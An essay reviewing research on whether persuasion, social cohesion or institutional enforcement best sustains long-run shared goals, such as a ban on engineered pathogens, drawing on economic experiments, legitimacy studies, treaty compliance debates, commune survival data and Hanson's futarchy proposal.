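# Enforcement versus persuasion in governing powerful technologies with long-run shared goals

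## Why long-run shared goals are hard to keep

A long-run shared goal is one that a society holds in common and must keep pursuing after the people who adopted it are gone. Keeping a river clean is a modest example. The most important of these goals are to prevent irreversible catastrophes, many of which come from transformative technologies. These are technologies that could change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, or destroy it. To govern such a technology, a society has to get a great many people to refrain, over many decades, from something that a few of them will have good reason to do. Writers on the subject disagree about whether to do this by winning people over to the goal, relying on group loyalty, compelling people through institutions, or combining these methods.

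Almost everyone alive would agree to the goal that nobody ever releases an engineered pandemic pathogen, a virus or bacterium altered to spread or kill more readily. But the agreement has to hold in every laboratory able to make one, including laboratories not yet built, and a single breach may be enough to lose everything. If 1,000 laboratories have the means, and each independently keeps the rule in a given year with 99.9 percent reliability, the chance that all of them keep it that year is about 37 percent.

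### Four ways the commitment decays

The best-known reason shared goals decay is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. For example, a country that skimps on inspecting its own laboratories still benefits from other countries' efforts to prevent engineered pandemics. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued more generally that, outside quite small groups, rational and self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless coercion or some similar device makes them.

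Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, compared Olson's claim with later experiments. In the standard experiment, each player decides how much of her money to put into a common pot. In a group of ten, a contribution of 10 units might pay 5 units to every member, so the group receives 50 while the giver gets back only half of what she gave. A purely selfish player gives nothing. Real players give 40 to 60 percent of what they have in the first round, which is more cooperation than Olson expected. Giving then declines, and over 70 percent of players give nothing in a round they know to be the last, which is closer to his claim.

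Short-term temptation can undo a commitment even when nobody is exploiting anyone else, because the gain from breaking the rule comes now and the harm is improbable or distant. A researcher may sincerely want to avoid a pandemic and still want the result a forbidden experiment would give her this year.

Later generations inherit a goal that they never chose. Floods offer an unusually long record of what happens next. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 settlements founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods. For about a generation after each flood, founders chose sites higher above the water. In the second generation, they chose heights comparable with those before the flood. Fanta and colleagues think that the memory died with the eyewitnesses, but they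 concede that later founders may have remembered well enough and decided that daily access to water was worth a flood once in several generations. That would be temptation rather than forgetting. Either tendency would make it hard to keep a long-run goal of preventing something rare.

The rate of forgetting varies. In the model of Dresden's flood history in *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters of a Sociohydrological Flood Risk Model*, public awareness halves in about 17 years, compared with 7 to 10 years in earlier literature, and preparedness halves in about 35. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* reports that only one of 16 European floods in those years stayed in public memory, perhaps because townspeople and local authorities put flood marks and plaques on well-known buildings. Deliberate reminders may therefore help. The pathogen case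 is harder in one respect, because success leaves no disaster to commemorate and no eyewitnesses to describe it.

Values can also drift while memory stays intact. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?* that over the last few centuries cultures have rejected religious texts that once bound them and have reinterpreted constitutions and laws liberally, so the commitments were lost even though the texts survived. A later society might keep a ban on releasing engineered pathogens but come to believe that it never covered a self-spreading vaccine for wild animals. The generation that made the ban and the one that inherited it would disagree about whether this was a betrayal of the goal or a sensible reading of it.

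### What each mechanism changes

Persuasion means getting people to act for a goal by changing what they believe or value, without threats or payments, so that they give the goal more weight when they decide. Social cohesion is attachment to a group strong enough that its members follow its norms to belong and to keep their standing with people whose opinion they care about. Institutional enforcement means that a body with authority monitors people and imposes penalties, which change the consequences of their choices, or makes binding decisions, which can take those choices away.

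Psychologists draw a similar distinction. Kelman (2005), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looked back on fifty years of work with a model of three processes. In compliance, a person goes along to get a reward or avoid a punishment, and only while being watched. In identification, she goes along to maintain a relationship that is part of how she defines herself, and does so while that relationship is on her mind. In internalization, she goes along because the conduct fits her own values, and she needs no outside support.

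In his original test, published in 1958, Kelman played Black college freshmen taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. He presented the speaker as powerful (able to control rewards), attractive or credible, and included another speaker with none of these qualities for comparison. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires, under different conditions. The powerful speaker influenced their answers only when he would see them. The attractive speaker did so when the students had him in mind, and the credible speaker did so regardless. One experiment on attitudes to a single issue can hardly establish what lasts for a century, but it makes it plausible that people's motive for good conduct determines when they stop.

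Kelman's categories match the three mechanisms closely but not exactly. Kelman counts the wish for approval as compliance, so a scientist who follows a norm only because her colleagues would otherwise shun her is in the same category as one who fears a fine. Under the definition of social cohesion, however, the first scientist belongs to that mechanism, because she is keeping her standing.

### A simple compliance condition

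The mechanisms fit into one inequality. A person keeps the rule when

b ≤ v + s + pF

where b is her gain from breaking it, v is how much she values the goal, s is the standing she would lose, p is the chance that someone catches her, and F is the penalty if they do. Persuasion works on v, social cohesion on s, and enforcement on p and F. The last term belongs to a tradition that goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* starts from the observation that nobody can take obedience to law for granted.

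Suppose a laboratory director could gain 100 units of value from a forbidden experiment. She values the goal at 30 and would lose 20 in standing. Inspectors have a 0.25 chance of catching her, and the penalty is 160. These add up to 30 + 20 + 0.25 × 160 = 90, which is less than 100, so she breaks the rule. If better inspection raises the chance to 0.4, the total is 30 + 20 + 64 = 114, so she follows the rule.

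Better inspection is one way to close the gap of 10. Others are raising v from 30 to 40, s from 20 to 30, or the penalty from 160 to 200. Decay in the shared goal can reopen the gap. If, with the better inspectors in place, a new director inherits the goal and values it at 10 instead of 30, the sum falls to 94 and the rule fails again, even though the law hasn't changed.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured a laboratory director's v, and a real director would not weigh her conscience and her fines so neatly on one scale. More seriously, the inequality treats the three terms as independent, as if a government could raise F without changing v or s. Experiments on promises and penalties test that assumption directly, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt it.

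*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) develops the same sum more fully. In its model, a person acts well when her intrinsic motivation, the incentive, and the esteem she gains from being seen to act well rather than badly add up to at least the cost. But esteem depends on what onlookers infer about her character, which in turn depends on how many others comply and how strong the incentive is. Stigma is greatest for the few who break a rule that nearly everyone keeps. Social pressure is weakest when keeping and breaking the rule are both common, because neither then reveals much about a person. Esteem (s) therefore depends partly on everyone else's intrinsic motivation (v) and incentives (F).

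People also draw conclusions from how severe a law's penalties are. If they suspect that the lawmaker knows how willing the public is to comply, they may take a stiff penalty as a sign that few would comply without one, and the norm weakens. If she instead knows better than they do how much harm a breach would cause, they may take the same penalty as a sign that the harm is great and become more motivated to comply. Bénabou and Tirole therefore recommend softer law in the first case and tougher law in the second. The second case seems likelier for engineered pathogens, because most citizens know little about the danger, though that is an inference from the model and not a finding.

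### People who cooperate if others do

The inequality also has no explicit term for what other people do, which most people care about a good deal. A conditional cooperator is someone who does their part as long as they expect enough others to do theirs. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr measured how common such people are. They put 44 students into groups of four, gave each 20 tokens, and asked how many they would contribute to a common project for every possible average contribution by the other three. The students played only once, so nobody had a reputation to build.

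Half of the participants (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these 22 matched the others exactly, and most gave somewhat less. Another thirteen participants gave nothing whatever the others did, and six raised their contributions up to a point and then cut them. The sample is small, but the pattern has held up. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that conditional cooperation predominates, free riding is frequent, and substantial giving regardless of what others do is very rare.

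This mixture is unstable. For example, three members of a four-person group might each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, while the fourth never gives. If the three start at 20 tokens, each sees an average of 13.3 and gives that next. Their contributions then fall to 8.9, 5.9, and under 3 by the sixth round, even though none of the three has become more selfish. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively suggest that this process explains why giving declines in nearly all such experiments. Real conditional cooperators give slightly less than the others' average, which speeds up the decline.

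Bad experience may also change what people want. Ostrom reports that in a one-shot game, 40 percent of 136 players ranked mutual cooperation above cheating a cooperative partner, though cheating paid better. Among 72 players who had been through 12 rounds with changing partners, many of whom had let them down, the figure was 19 percent. These were separate experiments, and 27 percent of students who only filled in a questionnaire gave the cooperative ranking, so some of the gap may come from the setting. The difference is still worrying for a goal that has to survive occasional cheating, because a person's v may fall after her neighbours cheat.

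### Goals with a price and goals without one

So far we have treated the goal as a preference that the director values at 30, and a large enough b outweighs that and everything else on the right-hand side of the inequality. A goal is non-negotiable when its holders refuse to trade it for ordinary benefits of any size, so no b on offer is large enough. Many religious and national commitments work this way, and psychologists call them sacred values. Following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, Hanson (2023) suggests in *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same* that treating things as sacred serves mainly to bind groups together.

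Whether people would abandon a shared goal for a large enough gain matters more the longer the goal has to last. Over a century, someone will have an exceptionally large amount to gain by abandoning it, such as a government losing a war or a company close to a discovery worth billions. A commitment that depends on the gain being small may hold in ordinary years, but it fails in that one. People who would keep the goal whatever the gain will still keep it then, but their commitment doesn't restrain people who don't share the goal.

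### Where the positions part

People who favour different mechanisms can all accept the inequality. They disagree about which terms a society can rely on.

People have long disagreed about whether agreements hold without force. Those who trust persuasion or cohesion can cite experiments in which people give substantial amounts without any threat of punishment. But giving falls in the later rounds of those experiments, which supports those who trust enforcement. They can also cite Ostrom's own observation that users monitor and sanction one another in every known self-organized arrangement for sharing a natural resource that has survived for several generations.

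They also differ over whether penalties weaken goodwill, an effect economists call crowding out. In the worked example, better inspection raised the director's total to 114. If the inspections also reduced her v and s by more than 14 combined, she would break the rule after all. On the combined view, a society doesn't have to choose between enforcement and persuasion. *Foundations of an Expanded Community of Fate* says that state coercion and social norms are both essential, and that "neither works without the other." This doesn't settle which should come first or how much force is too much.

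An advocate of enforcement will reply to the flood evidence that a statute stays in force even when people forget the danger. It does, but somebody still has to fund the inspectors, and people obey them more readily when they consider the rule legitimate. Legitimacy here means people's belief that whoever made the rule has the right to be obeyed, and that belief has to be passed from one generation to the next like any other.

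Finally, people disagree about whether later generations should be free to change the goal. Some would entrench it, making it harder to repeal than ordinary law or impossible to repeal lawfully. Others fear lock-in, a state in which a society can no longer change its goals or institutions for a very long time. Making a ban on engineered pathogens impossible to repeal would protect it from a careless generation, but would also prevent later generations from repealing it if they found a mistake in it.

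## The case for persuasion

Even a law that nobody can repeal needs people who are willing to keep it, so advocates of persuasion start with that willingness. In the worked example, the laboratory director stood to gain 100 from a forbidden experiment and valued the goal at only 30. If persuasion had raised that value above 100, she would have kept the rule even without inspectors or disapproving colleagues.

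Persuasion matters most where nobody is watching. Inspectors can visit only the laboratories they know about, and they look for what they have been told to find. A scientist who understands why engineered pathogens are dangerous will apply the same reasoning in a private workshop, or to a technique that the law's drafters never imagined. She also needs little supervision, so if most scientists are like her, a government can concentrate its inspectors on the rest. She can teach her students the reasons for the rule too, whereas students who have heard only about the fine have no reason to follow the rule once the fine lapses.

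Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, accept that the risk of punishment sometimes makes people comply, but warn that regulating people by threat can undermine their own commitment to rules and authorities. A government that relied on penalties from the start might therefore need more and more of them.

### Why people obey the law

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, which draws on a survey of Chicago residents. In 1984 interviewers telephoned 1,575 people and asked what they thought of the city's police and courts, what contact they had had with either in the past year, and how far they obeyed the law. A year later the interviewers questioned a random 804 of them again, so Tyler could check whether people whose opinions had changed had also changed their behaviour.

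In *Obeying the Law in America*, a later summary, Tyler ranks three influences on everyday compliance. The strongest was morality, or how far the law agreed with a person's own sense of right and wrong. Legitimacy came second and the perceived risk of punishment third. Morality and legitimacy influenced compliance independently of how likely people thought punishment was.

If a long-run goal depends on people keeping a ban because they think it is morally right, the goal is safe only as long as each generation agrees. Legitimacy could preserve a ban even after most people have forgotten its purpose, because they would still obey it out of respect for the institution that made it. But the ban would then be weaker if they stopped trusting that institution, even for reasons unrelated to pathogens.

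Tyler thinks authorities earn legitimacy mainly through fair procedures. He interviewed people who had appeared in Chicago's traffic court at a time when judges commonly dismissed the case of anyone who turned up. These people paid no fine and had no record, yet many were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a decision. In his account, people want a chance to be heard, neutral and respectful treatment, and authorities who consider their needs and are honest with them. He also finds that groups who disagree about which outcomes are fair agree much more about which procedures are fair. If this also held between generations, a fair procedure could help a goal last even among people who would not have chosen it.

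Later research supports parts of this account better than others. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) pooled 64 studies with 112,313 participants. People who thought the authorities were fair also tended to think them legitimate, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation between legitimacy and compliance was only 0.14. In the seven samples that followed people over time, it was 0.23, or 0.19 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished.

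The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one thing that the other statistically accounts for, so legitimacy accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in compliance across all the studies and about 5 percent in the samples followed over time. Tyler's evidence that deterrence is weak includes a review in which the perceived risk of punishment explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. The studies cover different offences and measure them differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that legitimacy is a much stronger influence than fear. Walters and Bolger didn't examine morality, which was the strongest influence in Chicago and the one closest to persuading people of a goal.

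It is less certain that fair treatment causes people to obey. Tyler cites a 1997 study in which people who felt that the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, when police were mostly not around. But Walters and Bolger report that the correlation in that study of 825 suspects was only 0.08. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that research has not plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes citizens more law-abiding, though they value it for its own sake. In reply to an earlier version of their critique, Tyler largely agreed that policing lacked experiments but thought experiments in other fields justified going ahead with reforms.

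A newer experiment mostly favours the critics. In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), a representative sample of 2,003 American adults read varying descriptions of a traffic stop. The officer's treatment of the driver affected how legitimate participants thought the police were, but had no statistically detectable effect on compliance. Follow-up questions raised doubts about how much the design could show about causes.

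All this research is about ordinary people and mostly about ordinary offences. It gives us reason to expect that most people will keep a rule they believe in, but it provides much less evidence about the rare person with the skill to make a pathogen and a strong reason to do so.

### Treaties as problems to manage

No world police force compels governments to keep their treaties, so if they generally keep them anyway, that would seem to be good evidence for persuasion. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) defend the assumption that states generally do, but they think nobody could verify it by counting. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the borders it respected against those it violated. Chayes and Chayes say the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them,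 is equally untestable.

They give several reasons for their assumption. Governments have limited time for analysis, so officials don't keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty. They follow the established rule unless something important has changed, and an official who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. States also consent to the treaties that bind them, usually after long negotiations in which they may revise their view of their own interests. Before the talks on protecting the ozone layer, the American position had to satisfy environmental, energy, trade and budget officials, among others. By the time a government signs, many of the people who could obstruct the treaty have already had a say in it.

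Finally, Chayes and Chayes argue that states feel obliged to keep their word. Their example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Without the treaty, a Soviet defence system would have led to a suitable military or political response, but under the treaty it would have been a betrayal, which they expect would have damaged cooperation in all areas for a long time. The example shows that promises matter, but it is not a pure case of persuasion, because a government that expects such a reaction has reason to fear breaking its promise as well as a duty to keep it.

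If states mostly mean to comply, something other than bad intent must explain their breaches. Chayes and Chayes and like-minded scholars, whom critics call the managerial school, blame unclear treaty language, governments' inability to do what they promised, and social or economic changes that governments can't control or adapt to quickly. Suppose a country has promised to inspect its laboratories but has no trained inspectors. A fine would leave it with less money to hire them. The managerial school would instead clarify the rule, train the inspectors, give the country time, and keep arguing with it.

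The managerial school puts great weight on making countries' conduct visible, rather than relying on trust alone. A government that expects others to discover a violation quickly has less to gain from it, even if nobody imposes a penalty. The school doubts that sanctions help much. They are costly and hard to organise, and usually only powerful countries can impose them on their own, which makes them look illegitimate. Retaliation can also set off further retaliation that does more damage than the original breach.

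### The objection from shallow treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties and that enforcement is usually slight, but deny that this shows enforcement is unimportant. They compare treaties to the music chosen by a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals. The orchestra may still make few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break.

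They want to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires almost no change will have excellent compliance, because b in the compliance condition is so small that almost any v is enough.

They then show why deeper treaties need heavier penalties, using a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its promise. The punishment for cheating is that the agreement lapses for a number of periods. Cheating doesn't pay when

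extra gain from cheating once ≤ benefit of the agreement per period × (d + d² + … + dᴺ)

where N is the number of periods of punishment and d is how much a country values the next period compared with this one. Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95. Two periods of punishment then outweigh a gain of up to 1.85 times the benefit per period, and punishment that never ends outweighs a gain of up to 19 times.

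As the tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. In the model, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even endless punishment can't support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about trade and would be different for pathogens. The general result holds wherever the temptation grows faster than the benefit. The penalty has to match what the cheater gains, however much harm the cheating does to others.

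The historical evidence is more mixed. Downs and colleagues find that many arms agreements were shallow. For instance, SALT II, a Cold War agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the total number of weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, stronger enforcement came with deeper commitments. Under the old world trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to larger cuts in trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization, they removed the veto and made permission to retaliate automatic. Depth and the extent of enforcement were also correlated, at 0.74, in one set of multilateral environmental agreements. That doesn't prove that the penalties made depth possible, since negotiators may add penalties to deep agreements simply because they believe in penalties.

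Downs and colleagues also deny that most serious breaches are accidents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Unclear treaty language does not explain an excess that large, and foreign technical assistance would hardly have prevented it. The managerial explanations also do little to account for breaches of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution. Its language is clear, its parties had enough time to adjust, and statistical analysis shows no sign that states with more political capacity complied better.

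Downs and colleagues admit that there are exceptions to their argument, such as the late Cold War and post-Cold War agreements that made deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces without formal penalties. They suggest that these cuts look deeper than they were, since the Soviet system that had built up the weapons was collapsing. That may be right, but it shows how much their argument depends on guessing what states would have done without a treaty.

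### What the managerial side can answer

*On Compliance* came out three years before this criticism, but its argument suggests a reply. If negotiations change what governments want, then persuasion may partly explain "what states would have done anyway". Downs and colleagues point out that most cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. But governments had been meeting about the ozone layer since 1977, a decade before they signed the protocol. The early cuts may show that the treaty asked for little, or that ten years of argument had worked before it took effect.

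Chayes and Chayes also concede much of the point about selection. They say governments that doubt others will comply may settle for a looser agreement, but that a loose agreement can lead to more serious attention to the problem. The main disagreement is over whether shallow agreements deepen without stronger penalties.

Soft law consists of standards with no binding legal force, such as declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct. AI companies' voluntary safety pledges work in much the same way. In 2000 the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that soft law is easier to negotiate than a binding treaty, requires governments to give up less control, and suits problems that they don't yet understand well. Governments can sign early, find out which rules work, and get used to explaining themselves to one another. They may make the standard binding later,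 when that is a smaller step than it would have been at the start.

If every laboratory follows a voluntary code, they may have been persuaded to, or the code may describe what they were already doing. Better evidence of persuasion would be a laboratory giving up work it had planned and wanted to do.

The critics are right that high compliance is weak evidence for persuasion, but they haven't shown that every deep agreement needs penalties. A ban on engineered pathogens would probably be shallow for most countries, which don't want to make them, and very deep for a government that thought such a weapon might save it from defeat. Persuasion might appear to work for decades before such a case arose.

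### Speaking for people not yet born

Most of the people who would benefit from a long-run goal can't take part in the debate about it. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed a method called future design to represent them. In a deliberation, some participants argue on behalf of an imaginary future generation, while the others speak as themselves. In 2015 the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, asked groups of residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. Wales gives a related task to a permanent official, its Future Generations Commissioner.

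Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues published a laboratory test of the method in 2017. Groups of three talked and then chose between two options. The first paid the group more but reduced what later groups could earn, while the second paid less and left later groups as well off as before. Groups faced no fine for choosing the first. Of the ordinary groups, 28 percent chose the second, sustainable option. When one of the three members had the job of speaking for later generations, 60 percent did.

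This effect is large, but the representatives may not have changed anyone's mind. Suppose each member of a three-person group has a 35 percent chance of favouring the sustainable option, and the majority decides. About 28 percent of groups will then choose it. If one member is certain to favour it, at least one of the other two must agree, and about 58 percent of groups will choose it. Adding a reliable vote could therefore produce nearly the whole increase. Future design might still be worth using, since giving future people a vote is valuable even if it persuades nobody. But a town council can give them a vote only in its own decisions, not in those of a foreign weapons programme.

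Even with a representative present, four in ten groups took the larger payment. A town can tolerate that if enough of its decisions go the other way. But a single release of an engineered pathogen could be catastrophic, so persuasion would have to work on everyone able to make one, including people who never join a deliberation and people who hear the whole argument and reject it.

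## The case for social cohesion

A scientist who hears the whole argument against engineered pathogens and rejects it may still obey the ban, because she would lose her colleagues' respect if she broke it. Advocates of social cohesion think that most commitments that require sacrifice last for similar reasons. In their view, people learn what their group treats as off limits and respect those limits to remain members, even if they can't explain the rules and nobody inspects their work.

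The economist Cameron Harwick (2020), in *Inside and Outside Perspectives on Institutions*, argues on theoretical grounds that rewards and penalties alone can't keep a large group of selfish people cooperating, since whoever punishes free riders bears a burden for everyone else's benefit. Hiring police only moves the problem, because someone must then make sure the police do their job. At least some people must therefore value cooperation beyond what they personally gain from it.

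### The sacred as a bond

Émile Durkheim's 1912 book *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* is the classic account of how groups produce such people. Durkheim thought a thing is sacred because of how a community treats it. Members set it apart from everyday things and surround it with prohibitions, and sharing these beliefs and practices unites them into a single moral community. When they gather for a ritual, they feel an excitement that comes from being together, but they credit it to their god or emblem. An insult to the sacred thing is therefore an insult to the group, and members will punish it even if it harms nobody.

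Hanson, who collected 68 features that go with treating things as sacred, draws on psychology to suggest that people view sacred things as if from far away, even when they are close, because this makes it easier for a group to see them the same way. If he is right, a group might agree for generations on "protect humanity from plagues" while disagreeing about every detailed version of it. The goal's vagueness would help it last but would also give later members plenty of room to reinterpret it.

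The psychologist Philip Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested parts of Durkheim's account in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), using experiments on taboo trade-offs. These tr-offs exchange a sacred value for an ordinary one, usually by putting a price on the sacred one. They predicted that people would be outraged at anyone who considered such a trade, and that people who had considered one themselves would try to reaffirm their loyalty to the group.

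For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political organisations and asked how they felt about five routine purchases, such as paying a house cleaner, and nine taboo ones, including buying votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On an index built from seven-point scales, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo purchases, but the libertarians, who favour free markets in nearly everything, hardly minded. There were only 12 libertarians, but the contrast fits Durkheim's view that the group decides what is sacred. Reading the list also seemed to make mainstream students more loyal. Liberals who had read it rated their willingness to campaign against legal sales of adoption rights at 5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for those who hadn't yet read it.

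In the second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director. In half of the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Outrage averaged 5.41 if he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 if he saved the boy. But a director who saved the boy after long thought provoked more outrage (3.43) than one who saved him at once (1.51). Other participants read about a director who had one liver for two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues call this choice a tragic trade-off because there is a sacred value on both sides. In this case, people thought better of the director if he deliberated.

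If biologists regarded the pathogen ban this way, a colleague would alarm them just by wondering aloud how valuable a forbidden experiment might be. She would struggle to find collaborators long before she did anything an inspector could discover.

These are reactions to imaginary cases, and Tetlock and colleagues point out that people's actual choices may contradict what they say. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman describes an experiment by the political scientist Timothy Ryan that used real money. Ryan offered people a bonus if they would let the researchers donate to a lobby group on the other side of an issue. Relatively few of those with strong moral convictions accepted. But a bonus in an experiment is much easier to turn down than a discovery worth billions.

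### Why communes demanded sacrifices

Communes provide evidence of how people behave over years. Their members chose to live and work together for an ideal, but each commune had a free-rider problem because members who avoided work could still eat. Costly signalling theory proposes that a group can address this problem by demanding sacrifices that only a committed person would think worthwhile, since nobody can observe commitment directly.

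Suppose living in a commune is worth 50 units a year to anyone, hardworking or not. Members must give up alcohol and attend long daily services, a burden of 20 units to a committed person and 70 to an uncommitted one. Only the committed will stay, so they can trust one another. If the rules were lighter, with burdens of 5 and 15, free riders would stay too. The theory depends on uncommitted people deciding that faking commitment isn't worth it. Researchers at LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory for the experimental study of religion, ran three studies with 1,341 participants to examine why uncommitted people don't imitate the committed. They propose that the answer may lie in how people estimate the burdens and benefits of signalling commitment.

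Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They used historical records to compare the taboos and rituals each commune imposed on its members with how long it survived. More demanding communes tended to last longer, but the relationship was stronger among religious communes than among secular ones. Religious communes were also much more likely to survive overall. Stephan and Stephan (1973) studied a separate set of 143 communes from between 1776 and 1900, and found that 63 percent of the religious communes survived for ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones.

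Sacrifice might do more for a religious commune than for a secular one for several reasons. Chvaja, Chinchilla and colleagues (2023), in *Religious costly signal induces more trustworthiness than secular costly signal*, point out that believers often think their god wants both the ritual and honest dealing, so performing the ritual also shows commitment to the group's other norms. Religious rules are harder to challenge because nobody can check what the god wants, whereas members of a secular commune can ask what a ban on alcohol is for and drop it if they don't like the answer. Believers may also fear a god who sees everything and punishes cheats. Potz (2023), in *Costly Commitments "Under His Eye"*, emphasises this last reason and doubts that religious sacrifices work as signals of commitment at all. On his account, they strengthen members' belief that someone is watching. If so, religious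 communes relied partly on a kind of enforcement, in which belief in a watching god took the place of paid inspectors.

Chvaja and colleagues also ran experiments in which Spaniards read invented Facebook posts about walking the pilgrimage route to Santiago de Compostela. In the first, 473 participants read posts whose writer had walked either 115 or 800 kilometres and described the journey as either an act of faith or a personal test. Across three experiments, participants considered pilgrims more trustworthy than people who had posted about other activities, and trusted long-distance pilgrims most. Both effects were stronger for religious pilgrimages. But in the first experiment Christians judged the religious posts and non-believers judged the secular ones, so the difference may come partly from the participants. The experiments also did not test whether pilgrims deserve this trust.

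Evidence from more recent communes casts doubt on the whole pattern. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, took 454 communes from a 1995 directory and checked which still existed in 2000. They found that 86 percent of the religious communes had survived, compared with 78 percent of the others. When they controlled for size, age, land ownership and other features, the effect of religion was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that most earlier researchers had been wrong about it.

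Their figures don't justify such a strong conclusion. The odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of folding) were about 1.8 times as high for religious communes in the raw data, and still about 1.5 times as high with the controls. Missing data had cut the sample to 233 communes, too few to distinguish an effect of that size from none. Controlling for age is also questionable. If religion helps communes last, religious communes will tend to be older, as they were here by about 3.5 years, and controlling for age will remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

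Other results in the study fit costly signalling less well. Charging a joining fee, pooling income and living in the countryside had no significant effect on survival, though these may be mild demands compared with a lifetime of taboos. Owning the land multiplied a commune's odds of survival by about 2.5, so even a group that depends on loyalty may need secure legal title.

### Hanson's proposal for a sacred goal

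A society that wants this kind of commitment to a worldly goal would need a substitute for religious belief. Robin Hanson proposes one as part of his answer to a larger problem he calls cultural drift. In *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultures used to stay adaptive, meaning suited to surviving and spreading, without anybody planning it. There were many cultures, and those with harmful customs lost out to the rest. This process requires enough variety among cultures, enough pressure on them, and suitable rates of change, and he thinks the modern world falls far short on all three. It has something close to a single global culture, which can acquire harmful customs without a rival to replace it. He expects civilisation to collapse eventually as a result.

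Hanson considers four remedies. A society could forbid people to question tradition, or let elites debate tradition while rewarding them for defending it. It could instead aim directly at staying adaptive, but adaptiveness is hard to measure. He prefers the fourth, which is to pursue a goal that tends to accompany adaptiveness and that people can more easily treat as sacred.

To pursue the goal competently, he would use futarchy, a form of government he invented. Citizens vote on a measure of success. For each proposed policy, betting markets estimate what the measure will be if the government adopts the policy and what it will be otherwise, and the government adopts the policy if the first estimate is higher. As he explains in *Futarchy Futurism*, speculators would settle disputes about facts, and public debate could focus on values.

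In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson suggests that a large country or group of countries give perhaps 30 percent of the weight in this measure to a sacred long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation couldn't achieve. His examples are getting a million people living in space and achieving immortality. The other 70 percent would go to things like peace, income, respect and leisure. If the markets predict that a policy will raise the score for the space goal by 10 points and lower the score for everything else by 4, the total changes by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, so the government adopts the policy. If the policy were instead expected to lower the score for everything else by 5 points, the total would fall by 0.5 and the government would reject it.

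Such a government would sometimes ask a great deal of its citizens. Hanson says people might then abandon a mundane goal but suffer proudly for a sacred one. He would use early test markets to find out which goal, and what weight on it, would give the best chance of preventing collapse. Where the markets left it unclear how to proceed, he expects the government to support smaller experiments.

Hanson gives little evidence for these claims. His diagnosis is a theory about how cultures evolve, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias asks why science, mathematics and language haven't decayed too if undirected change is so harmful. To support his preference for a sacred goal, Hanson cites a poll in which about half the respondents picked it as the most promising of the four remedies, and notes that eight AI language models also ranked it first. These results suggest that the idea is appealing, but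 not that anyone would accept a lower income for the sake of a city in space.

Hanson also draws an analogy with companies, which according to him stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for less than 20 years, mostly because their cultures go bad. Two-thirds of their attempts to change those cultures fail, he says. One reader suggests a simpler explanation, that firms get into the index partly by luck and their luck runs out. Hanson admits that futarchy might not be able to guide a civilisation, and wants to practise on companies first, using linked markets that predict a firm's culture, policies and share price. Another reader doubts that futarchy would help with drift at all. This reader argues that betting markets work best for large decisions, so they would favour large organisations, and the world would lose more of the cultural variety that Hanson thinks it needs.

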